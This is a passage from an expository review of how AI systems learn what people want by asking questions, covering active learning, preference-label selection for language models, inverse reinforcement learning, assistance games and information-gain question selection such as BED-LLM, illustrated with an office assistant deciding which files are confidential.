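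Complicated rules also reduce the advantage. Suppose whether a file is confidential depends on 20 yes-or-no features, with no pattern. There are about a million combinations, and a label for one gives no information about the others. Choosing which files to label then helps only by avoiding repeated combinations. Real rules have more structure, but Zhu notes that theorists have typically found exponential savings only for fairly simple classes of rules and under favourable noise.

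One remedy is to ask about several cases at once. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies learners that can ask about a region of cases. One such question can replace many questions about single cases if the region is easy to describe. For example, the assistant might ask whether every unstamped file with personal data is confidential. A single such file labelled "not confidential" would show that the answer is no, but one label could not confirm that the rule holds for every file.

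### Tanks or sunshine?

According to an old parable, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones in photographs. It did so well that the researchers became suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which differ on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and even what the network had learned. None leads back to a primary source. The story likely began at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed this, and the researchers he was probably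 questioning seem to have processed their photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness.

The story is still useful as a parable because it shows the difference between two kinds of question. A boundary question asks where the limits of one concept lie, and a concept question asks which of several concepts the supervisor meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines that the network can ask for labels. Since brightness is a simple idea, the network would probably learn it first and then ask about images of intermediate brightness. The user, not knowing what was going on, would label these meaningless images "not tanks", and the network would conclude that only very sunny pictures count, having found the boundary of the wrong concept. Labelling a single photograph of an American tank in sunshine would have exposed the mistake.

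For the office assistant, "does a stamp on the envelope count?" is a boundary question about S. Q1 is a concept question, although it too only asks for a label. Whether the assistant asks Q1 depends on its hypotheses. If they include S, P and N, it will choose Q1 by information gain. Ordinary active learning often fits a single model to the labels so far and asks about the cases nearest that model's boundary. This is sensible when the designer has already chosen the right features and only the details are missing, but in value learning the examples often fit several quite different concepts. With this method, Soares's system, which might mistake "looks happy" for "is happy", could keep asking how wide a smile has to be without discovering the mistake.

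Arbital suggests that a learner could notice a rival concept by blocking the one it has learned and checking whether another also fits the labels, or by looking for something else that the positive examples share. An assistant that ignored the stamps might notice that every file the manager had called confidential also contained personal data. A commenter on the article objects that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what a person would say about two competing classifications, so the difficulty is making it want to ask. The reply is that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what one wants, can't rely on having solved that problem.

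### A research agenda on ambiguity

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed this problem first among the eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted a learner that recognises when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and asks a person only then. A Bayesian classifier could do this for the tanks if it had a variable for how much brightness matters, because it would then be unsure about an American tank in sunshine. They admit that the hard part is having the right variables.

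They also considered "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a case only when all of them agree. Otherwise it reports that it doesn't know, and a person supplies the label. If the manager never made mistakes, an assistant with S, P and N would ask at most two questions, because each answer would rule out at least one meaning. If one of the three meanings were also correct, the assistant would never send a confidential file while it was learning. With 1,000 meanings, it might need 999 questions because it has to take files in the order they arrive. A learner that could pick its cases might need only ten.

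The guarantee also requires the correct meaning to be on the list. If the manager's rule also covers mergers, a "no" to Q1 leaves only S, and the assistant sends the merger memo without asking. In a version of KWIK that tolerates missing hypotheses, the number of labels required can grow exponentially with the number of features. Taylor and colleagues rejected methods that are right 95% of the time because a single error could be unacceptable in the systems they had in mind.

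Taylor and colleagues' main complaint was that active learning theory usually assumed either very simple rules or new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Zhu's thesis makes progress on the first point by proving guarantees for neural networks, which need exponentially fewer labels if they may abstain. It still measures error on cases from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover Taylor and colleagues' example of the Soviets disguising their tanks after learning about the network.

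The best practical evidence comes from *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which tested a real version of the tank problem. It used pictures of landbirds and waterbirds that an earlier team had edited onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures the background matched the bird, so a model could score well using only the background. The learner requested labels for the pictures it was least confident about, an ordinary boundary-seeking method.

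A model pretrained on a large, general set of images selected pictures with mismatched backgrounds for labelling far more often than chance. On a test where half the backgrounds were mismatched, its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with labels for randomly chosen pictures, and it matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth of the labels. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing which examples to have labelled, or did worse.

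So a boundary-seeking learner can end up asking concept questions, provided that its features already distinguish the bird from the background. That makes a poor starting model a third condition, besides noise and complicated rules, under which the advantage disappears. But the learner could only choose from existing pictures, and about one in twenty of those was mismatched. In the tank story there were none, so the network would have had to create a new picture or ask in words. (A later section covers questions that language models write themselves.)

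### Preference labels for language models

Researchers have proposed many ways to choose which pairs of responses people compare when developers train a chatbot. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes half a dozen, then considers how to divide a limited number of labels among different kinds of people. Many of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs without building a separate reward model.

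In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of conventional RLHF with 200,000. Their system estimates its own uncertainty about the reward and uses it to choose which comparisons to ask about. Unlike the conventional method, it also updates the chatbot as labels arrive and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so the tenfold gain can't be attributed to the choice of questions alone. The researchers expect a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

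*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of selection better. Thirty language models responded to each of about 60,000 prompts. Each selection method then picked two responses per prompt, and another language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same model on each resulting dataset, once as a chatbot with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows how much each trained model improved over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats differences below 0.008 in the chatbot column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as insignificant.

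| How the method picks two responses | Chatbot, four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are each likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One from a small model and one from a large model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

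For the chatbot, asking about the most uncertain comparisons was worse than picking comparisons at random. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat 60,000 random ones. But the highest score came from a method that asked no questions and assumed that the large model's response was better. These results are therefore good evidence that pairs with a clear difference in quality make good training data, but weak evidence that it helps to ask about what the system doesn't know.

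The reward-model results are closer to value learning, because a reward model estimates what the judge prefers. Labelling randomly selected pairs worked well here. The best selection method still did better, but the reduction in labelling was smaller. It needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing examples over picking them at random. The researchers trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Their method chose prompts where the model was most uncertain, then pairs of responses that it scored very differently. The resulting chatbots didn't win significantly more comparisons than those trained on random pairs, and each round of choosing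 and training took about 20 times as long.

The only exception among the four models was Gemma-2B. When it learned harmlessness from random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. With chosen pairs, the score hardly changed. Results varied greatly between the random runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the drop. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs may help prevent collapse in fragile models, but they don't recommend it as a default.

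Both studies tried to find large gaps, so it is surprising that only one found a large gain. A likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's response with a weak one's, while Oh and colleagues took both responses from the model they were training, so even the widest gap may have been narrow. Neither study tested this explanation. Both studies also used an AI judge as the supervisor, so the results may not apply to people, who tire and disagree with one another.

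Researchers also disagree about whether to look for large gaps. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that near-ties are the most informative pairs, because a learner can already tell which response wins when the gap is large. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, and their methods did better than earlier ones on real preference data. The difference in goals only partly explains the disagreement. A chatbot can improve without learning to rank two good responses, but large gaps also helped the reward models in the table. Near-ties are also harder to answer. Under the exponential answer model with a β of 1, a person comparing two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 picks the better one only 52% of the time.

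The office assistant's problem is more like content moderation, which requires applying a written policy to new cases. Krause and Chang (2025) report in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* that a Google method for choosing examples cut the data needed to train a language model on unsafe advertisements by orders of magnitude. The method also depends on unusually good labels, so selection alone may not explain a reduction of that size.

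### What random labels do better

If one file in a hundred is useful and each label takes the manager as long as an answer, asking takes a hundredth of the manager's time. But passive labels are often a by-product of work people do anyway. If they take no extra work, the assistant may do better to wait for them, unless a client needs the file now. Firms can also buy labels in bulk from many people at once, while an active learner usually has to wait for some answers before choosing its next questions.

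Labels gathered for one learner may also work badly for another. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the pairs from a small and a large model worked best for DPO, but they produced poor reward models and lost much of their advantage under two other training methods. Random pairs did remarkably well under those two methods, but only in large numbers.

A random sample is also the simplest way to find out how often the assistant is wrong. If the manager labels 300 randomly chosen files and the assistant has classified them all correctly, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Suppose the assistant instead asks about 20 files that it can't classify, and ten turn out to be confidential. Because it picked the hardest files, it can't conclude that half of the firm's files are confidential, or that it would misclassify half of them.

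The same sample can reveal a meaning that isn't on the list. If one file in a hundred is an unstamped merger memo, a random sample of 300 files has a 95% chance of including at least one. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain would have no particular reason to ask about these memos. If the manager unexpectedly labels one of them "confidential", that could be a slip, but several such labels would suggest that S, P and N are all wrong. The assistant could therefore use questions to decide between the meanings it has thought of, and occasionally ask the manager to label a small random sample in case it has missed one.

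## What do questions add to demonstrations?

A label shows the office assistant what the manager thinks of one file, but a demonstration can show it more, because people make many choices during a task. Suppose a client asks about next year's spending and the manager replies with a published summary. The assistant learns that the manager preferred this to sending the draft budget or refusing to answer. It doesn't learn which of those two the manager would have chosen if there had been no summary.

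### Why behaviour fits many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what somebody did in a situation and a description of that situation, including the available actions and their likely effects. It then looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice, or close to it. The Bayesian version usually relies on the exponential answer model.

Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A function that gives every action the same reward fits anything the supervisor does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged. Two reward functions can also agree about the best option in every situation the supervisor faced, but disagree about the rejected options or about situations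 that never came up. A designer can exclude constant rewards and fix a scale, but needs more evidence to settle disagreements about options the supervisor didn't take.

Watching the manager for longer may not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses which reward functions remain possible even after unlimited data, and there can be many. The paper also notes that this is often harmless, because they may all lead to the same behaviour. For example, an assistant that always has a published summary to send doesn't need to know how the manager ranks the alternatives.

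The ambiguity matters when the situation changes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) shows a person walking to the same reward through three different mazes. A standard Bayesian method inferred a different pattern of rewards from each maze.

In principle, mistakes can reveal how a person ranks the rejected options. If the manager makes mistakes in the way the exponential model predicts, they will accidentally choose the second-best option more often than the third-best. But the assistant would need to see many mistakes and be right about why they happened.

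Inattention also makes demonstrations ambiguous, which is why the coffee-carrying robot of Merker and colleagues asks about the laptop. In their model, each feature's effect on a demonstration depends on its true weight multiplied by the attention the person paid to it. If this product is near zero, either the weight or the attention could be near zero, and the demonstrations are equally likely in both cases.

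### Alice and the overnight flight

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows how a question can reveal what a person thinks of the rejected options. In its example, a program buys flights for Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight.

Alice writes a reward function for a program that buys flights and tests it on a few examples. At first she penalizes only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She prefers a $7 nonstop flight, so she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The program now picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight in her tests, so she forgot to penalize those. The next time she uses it, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

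An earlier method, inverse reward design, already treats what Alice wrote as evidence about her wishes instead of as a complete statement of them. It assumes she is likely to write a function that leads to good choices in the training environment, which here means the flights she tested. For a written function w and a true reward function r, the answer model is:

P(w | r) is proportional to exp(β × expected true reward, under r, of what the program does in training when it follows w)

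This makes the system suitably unsure about features Alice left out, but the system can't infer that she dislikes overnight flights. Her function shows only that the $7 flight is the best one available, which is true whether or not she minds flying overnight.

The active version therefore asks her about two worse flights, the $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight. If each has one stop, the function she wrote scores them −11 and −13, so the overnight flight ranks higher. With her real penalty of 3 for flying overnight, the scores are −14 and −13, so she prefers the daytime flight. The system offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to buying the $6 flight and the other to buying the $8 flight. She chooses the second, and the system infers that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price.

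Mindermann and colleagues explain the advantage by counting possible outcomes. Suppose there are ten reward functions and Alice never makes a mistake. Asking her to pick the best one has only ten possible outcomes. If the system can instead ask her to compare any two, it can eventually learn her complete ranking, and there are 3,628,800 possible rankings.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks with simulated answers and 20 questions per run. In the flight task, the system had to choose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 100 squares containing walls and 20 objects, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. Each run normally used a million candidate reward functions. After each question, they measured how much reward the system lost by acting on its current beliefs in new environments.

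One comparison of small questions with full inverse reward design used a reduced set of 10,000 candidate reward functions and chose the small questions at random. Choosing among all 10,000 functions gave the most information at first. But after as few as five questions, the small questions led to better choices in new environments, because repeatedly picking the best of all 10,000 functions gave little information about the rest.

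Choosing the questions for their expected information gain helped further. With five reward functions in each question, chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. The difference grew over time, which makes sense because a random question is less likely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains near the end. The system built each question by adding one reward function at a time, which was quick and worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

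People could find it hard to compare whole reward functions that differ in many ways at once. Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which most of the weights are fixed and Alice sets one or a few others, perhaps by moving a slider and watching which flight the program would buy. These questions worked well in simulation, even with one adjustable weight. They also worked when the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, as long as the system's candidates included such interactions. When the candidates didn't include them, the system became confident but still chose badly.

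The experiment makes a good case for asking about inferior options, but it doesn't show how well real people would answer. The simulated answers came from the same model the system used to interpret them. The researchers also assumed that people would be as accurate with long lists as with short ones. They call this assumption unrealistic, and if anything it favoured the larger questions. If none of the training flights had been overnight, comparing them could not have revealed Alice's dislike of overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the system could design new environments to fill such gaps.

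For the office assistant, the equivalent question is "If there were no published summary, should I send the draft budget or refuse?" The manager can answer in a few seconds, but could only demonstrate the answer once a client asked something that no published document answers.

### Asking what the supervisor would do

A system can also ask for a very small demonstration. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) studies a machine that asks its human operator what they would do in a particular situation, which can be the machine's present one or one it may never reach. The machine already has a model of how its actions affect the world, but not of what the operator values.

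As with a demonstration, the machine learns from the answer which action the operator thinks is best. The exponential formula scores each action by the total reward it would eventually bring if the operator acted perfectly afterwards. An operator who says "turn left" might value something at the next corner or something a mile away, so one answer can change the machine's beliefs about the value of distant places.

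This kind of question doesn't necessarily reveal how the operator ranks the rejected options. If the machine asked Alice what she would do with the original flights, she would pick the $7 one again. But the machine could ask what she would do if that flight were full, and her answer would give the same information as the comparison between the other two.

Cohn and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which situation to ask about. One picks the question with the highest value of information, counting long-term reward from the machine's current position. The other picks the situation where the operator's action is most uncertain. They first tried both on a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate reward functions, asking up to five questions. When later rewards counted for very little, choosing by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, because it often asked about distant squares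 that hardly mattered. Choosing by value of information concentrated on squares near the start and did better. It also did better when later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, by concentrating on the area around the goal. At one intermediate setting, choosing by uncertainty moved ahead by the fourth question.

In a driving simulator, calculating the uncertainty of a situation was about 200 times faster than calculating the value of asking about it. When time was short, the best method was a hybrid that used uncertainty to shortlist questions and then picked the one most valuable to ask. The "operator" was again a program. A human driver would need to see the hypothetical traffic, which Cohn and colleagues suggest showing in a video clip or an annotated picture.

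One answer can also cover many situations. *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) describes a system that first learns from demonstrations, then groups similar situations and asks for advice about the group where it is least certain. A car might ask what to do at yellow lights in general, instead of at one intersection. The driver could reply that braking is good and accelerating is bad, without mentioning steering, since some drivers will be turning right. If the system groups situations wrongly, the advice will be wrong for some of them.

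A system can also choose a situation and watch what the person does in it, instead of asking for an answer. Kleine Büning and colleagues consider a machine that opens and closes doors in a maze while a person walks to a goal the machine doesn't know. By changing the layout, the machine can see which routes the person takes when the usual one is blocked. In experiments, a learner that changed the environment estimated the rewards much better than one that watched the person in a single fixed environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a learner that chooses the conditions for each demonstration, such as how the environment responds to actions. The rewards it learned worked as well under other conditions as those learned by the methods it was compared with, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations.

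These results make the distinction between demonstrating and answering less clear, because much of the benefit comes from letting the learner choose what it sees, whether the person then speaks or acts. But a machine that blocks a person's usual route to find out where they are going also makes their walk longer, so asking would often be kinder.

### Demonstrations first, questions second

Demonstrations and questions can fill each other's gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason to combine sources, since one may remove ambiguity that another leaves. The obvious approach is to form a prior from demonstrations and then refine it with questions.

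*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) offers a proof that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is at least as good as the reverse. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, because the person doesn't adapt it to what the robot has asked. A question, however, can be better if the robot chooses it after seeing the demonstration. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot chooses each question greedily, without planning for later ones. In the paper's experiments, though, the robot did learn more efficiently when demonstrations came first.

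Researchers simulated three tasks and counted how many questions a robot without a demonstration had to ask to match a robot that had seen one good demonstration and asked ten questions.

| Task | One demonstration, then questions | Questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration saved between 10 and 25 questions. With the robot arm, though, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, but still did better than with none. Good demonstrations are hard to give with this arm, and several poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong rewards, which it then had to correct by asking questions.

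In one study, 15 people trained a real robot arm in two ways. They gave five demonstrations by keyboard in one, and in the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated robot would learn about equally well from each. People judged that the robot did the task better when they had used questions, and they preferred to train it that way (p < 0.05 for both).

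Some robots that learned only from demonstrations didn't reach for the target. They had learned to give too much weight to avoiding an obstacle. This did no harm in training, but in one test layout the obstacle was closer, and avoiding it outweighed everything else. The demonstrations were consistent with both a sensible reward function and a bad one, and the difference showed only when the layout changed.

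But people did not find the questions significantly easier than demonstrating. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one, and some people complained about the wait. The study is also weaker evidence about tasks that people do well, because many participants struggled to control the arm.

Even a skilled person's demonstrations can mislead an AI system about what that person wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that copied their driving perfectly would still be too aggressive for them, and it could learn how they want it to drive by asking.

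Designers also have to make sure that adding questions does not cause a system to lose what it learned from demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that some systems that combine the two may forget, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contain. Other systems turn ranked demonstrations into pairs and learn which of each pair is better. This loses much of the information in a demonstration, because someone who demonstrates a path has also chosen it over many paths that nobody demonstrated.

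### What people can show but not say

Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide much more, such as the style and timing of a movement. A manager might be very good at calming an angry client but unable to explain how. An AI assistant could learn a lot from reading twenty of the manager's replies, and it would have trouble thinking of the right questions before reading any.

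People can also change what they do to help a learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the assistance game, show that this can be worth a small sacrifice. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

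Suppose a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Making two staples leads to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested whether a robot learns more from a demonstrator who is trying to teach. A simulated person steered through a grid with several areas of high reward while the robot watched. Halfway through each run, the robot was moved to a random square and had to act alone. A demonstrator who only wanted reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was, while a demonstrator who wanted to teach visited other good areas too. Across 500 random reward settings, with either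 three or ten features, robots that watched the teacher inferred the rewards more accurately and lost less reward when they acted alone (p < 0.0001).

The robots in this experiment used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which interpreted the person's actions as if they were simply doing the task. So a person may be able to teach a robot that doesn't model them as a teacher. The robot did best when it modelled the person as fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing when it modelled their behaviour as random. When it modelled them as perfect, so many reward functions predicted the same path that the teacher couldn't signal which was right.

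This is the best evidence here that demonstrations can partly replace questions. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly what it valued and how the robot would interpret each movement. A real manager would have to guess what the assistant had misunderstood unless the assistant asked a question.

Merker and colleagues found some support for combining questions with demonstrations. Their robot told people what it was uncertain about, such as how to handle distance to the laptop, and then asked for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this than after receiving no guidance or only watching the robot move. Merker and colleagues later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, because someone who had struggled to demonstrate a feature once might well struggle again.

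### An assistant that could not ask

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest example of an assistant that manages without asking questions. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but it can't ask questions.

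The system learns by watching what the person builds and corrects. When a person outlines a foundation, it digs out the rest. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The system uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then searches for sequences of actions likely to bring the building closer to the plan.

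Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated builder based on recordings of five people and a planning method. They then tested the assistant on houses it hadn't seen, again with the simulated builder. It placed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on example responses, placed only 3% and saved the builder about four actions.

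Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

An assistant can be useful without asking questions, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. Yes-or-no questions alone would be a poor way to identify a plan, since it would take at least 1,300 of them if all 10^400 plans were equally likely. Real houses are much more predictable than that, and the assistant had learned from many examples what houses look like. It could therefore infer something about the plan from each block the person placed, without making them stop to answer questions.

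But Minecraft is unusually well suited to an assistant that learns from what a person does without asking questions. The person is already building, so the assistant constantly gets new evidence, and a wrong block is easy to fix because either player can remove it. The assistant can therefore act on its best guess and wait for a correction. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an otherwise identical assistant that could ask questions, so we can't tell from their results how many of its mistakes a question would have prevented. They expect that a language model trained in the same way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in a message or two.

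The office assistant is in a worse position, because the manager can't take back the draft budget once a client has read it. The assistant could still learn from corrections by preparing emails for the manager to edit and send.

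## How do language models decide whether and what to ask?

A language model can ask a question in ordinary English and read whatever the supervisor types back, so it doesn't need the fixed question forms used in the robotics experiments, such as "which of these two movements do you prefer?" But the calculations behind those questions used a list of candidate meanings, a prior for each and a probability for every answer. Nobody can list every possible meaning of "confidential", or every reply a manager might type.

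Researchers get around this by getting the missing pieces from the language model. The model writes a sample of descriptions, which serve as the candidate meanings. It also predicts what the reply would be if a given description were true, and these predictions serve as the answer model. The system can then estimate a question's expected information gain by averaging over the sample.

### BED-LLM, step by step

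Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply this idea to 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something, such as an animal, and the other tries to identify it with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. ("BED" stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that information gain comes from.) Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model writes a varied list of things that fit the answers so far, aiming for at least 15. A filter removes any that contradict an earlier answer, and the system treats the rest as equally likely.
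2. The model proposes 15 questions, with instructions to split the list into roughly equal groups.
3. For every question and every item on the list, the model gives the probability of each possible answer. The system uses these to calculate the question's information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest score.
5. It adds the answer to the record and starts again, keeping the items that still fit.

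The filter matters because language models are poor at keeping track of what they have learned. In one game, after answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list of candidates. Models also repeat the same few guesses. When the researchers drew 200 guesses one at a time, a handful of famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of them. BED-LLM therefore requests a whole list at once and ignores how likely the model rates each item.

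As in the robotics experiments, subtracting noise rules out useless questions. In the paper's example, the only information given is that the person is a man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80, while "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.01, because knowing the person's name would hardly help anyone predict the answer.

The order of the calculation also matters for a language model. A Bayesian reasoner can start from a possible meaning and predict the answer, or start from a possible answer and infer the meaning, and get the same joint probabilities either way, but a language model generally doesn't. Choudhury and colleagues have the model predict the answer from the meaning, because it can give a sensible probability for "yes" more easily than for a name or a paragraph. When they reversed the order, GPT-4o's success rate at identifying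 animals fell from 93% to 70%.

The office assistant could use the same procedure on a list of descriptions such as S, P and N. Because the system treats them as equally likely, Q1 and Q2 would tie at 0.48 bits. Suppose the assistant asks Q1, about the phone list, and the manager says yes. BED-LLM's filter drops any description under which an observed answer had a probability below 0.2. This answer had a probability of 0.1 under S, so the filter removes S, whereas Bayes' rule would only have made it less likely. If S was correct and the manager's "yes" was a slip, the assistant can't recover S while that answer stays in the record. This does little harm in a guessing game with reliable answers, but an assistant with a hurried manager would need a less strict filter.

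On the other hand, a language model can add to the list. Suppose the manager next says that the draft budget isn't confidential but a merger memo is. None of S, P and N fits all three answers. A system with a fixed list would have to pick the least bad of them, while a language model can write a new description, such as "stamped files, personal data and anything about a merger". The model still has to come up with the merger category, but the manager's answer strongly suggests it.

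### How much does the calculation add?

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on a guessing game, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things as targets. The questioner never saw the list of targets. A second language model, which knew the target, answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o had identified the target by the end of the game.

| How the system chooses its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
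|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks whatever it likes | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons in writing before it asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picks from a list of candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The system picks the most even split, ignoring noise | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| The system picks the highest information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across the models and problem sets, BED-LLM beat plain asking by 37.4 percentage points on average. Some of that lead comes from filtering its final guesses against the record, which the plain version doesn't do. The third row is a fairer test of how questions are chosen, because the model there had the same filter and the same way of generating candidate questions, but used its own judgment to choose one. Choosing by calculated information gain instead added 22 to 36 points. With the full calculation but no filter, the model identified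 only 25% of the animals.

The calculation is slow. For the animals, the language model Qwen2.5-72B took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes without it. A small sample of hypotheses may be enough, though. In one game, ranking five candidate questions with ten hypotheses gave the same order as ranking them with 85.

A second test was about taste in films. The researchers took film ratings from 200 real people and had a language model summarise each person's taste in a paragraph. Another model then played that person, answered five multiple-choice questions and rated ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model left to choose its own questions, though this baseline was more competitive here than in the game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer, without subtracting noise, did no better than the baseline.

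Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that also chooses questions by information gain. It was more likely to find the customer's preferred product than models given ordinary prompts, but the demonstration was small and used a fixed list of products.

### When the answer is a program

Choosing the most even split, the fourth row of the table, is close to a method that Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues had already tested on computer code in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025). They call a task ambiguous when the person would reject some of the solutions that meet its stated requirements. "Write a function to search for an item in a list" is ambiguous because the function could return the item's position or just "true", and the request doesn't mention duplicates.

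This definition separates ambiguity from the model's own uncertainty. A model may write ten different programs because the request is vague, or because the problem is hard and nine of the programs are wrong. In the second case the user has nothing to clarify.

The method samples several programs that meet the requirements and proposes five questions. Each question is a test case, either closed ("should this input give 3?") or open ("what should this input give?"). The system runs every sampled program on each test to see exactly how that program would answer, so this step needs no language model. It then asks the question that divides the programs most evenly.

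A question with n possible answers can provide at most log₂ n bits of information, so open questions can provide more. At the extreme, a model could show the user every candidate program and ask which one they want. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this because the user would have to read every program, and they favour questions with few possible answers.

The method was tested on 48 programming tasks, with four questions per task. The answers came from a correct program rather than a person. Language models wrote correct programs more often after asking questions chosen this way than after asking questions they had come up with unaided. Some of the improvement may come from the answers serving as extra test cases, which help a model even when the task is already clear.

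The advantage was smaller for more capable models, both here and in a game of 20 Questions with 15 animals. This suggests that better models might eventually choose well without the calculation. But in Choudhury and colleagues' results on animals, GPT-4o gained slightly more than the less capable GPT-4o-mini (48 points versus 44). All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows whether current models choose well without the calculation.

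Kobalczyk and colleagues leave two problems open: how a system can tell that a task is ambiguous, and when it has asked enough.

### Ask now, or act and be corrected?

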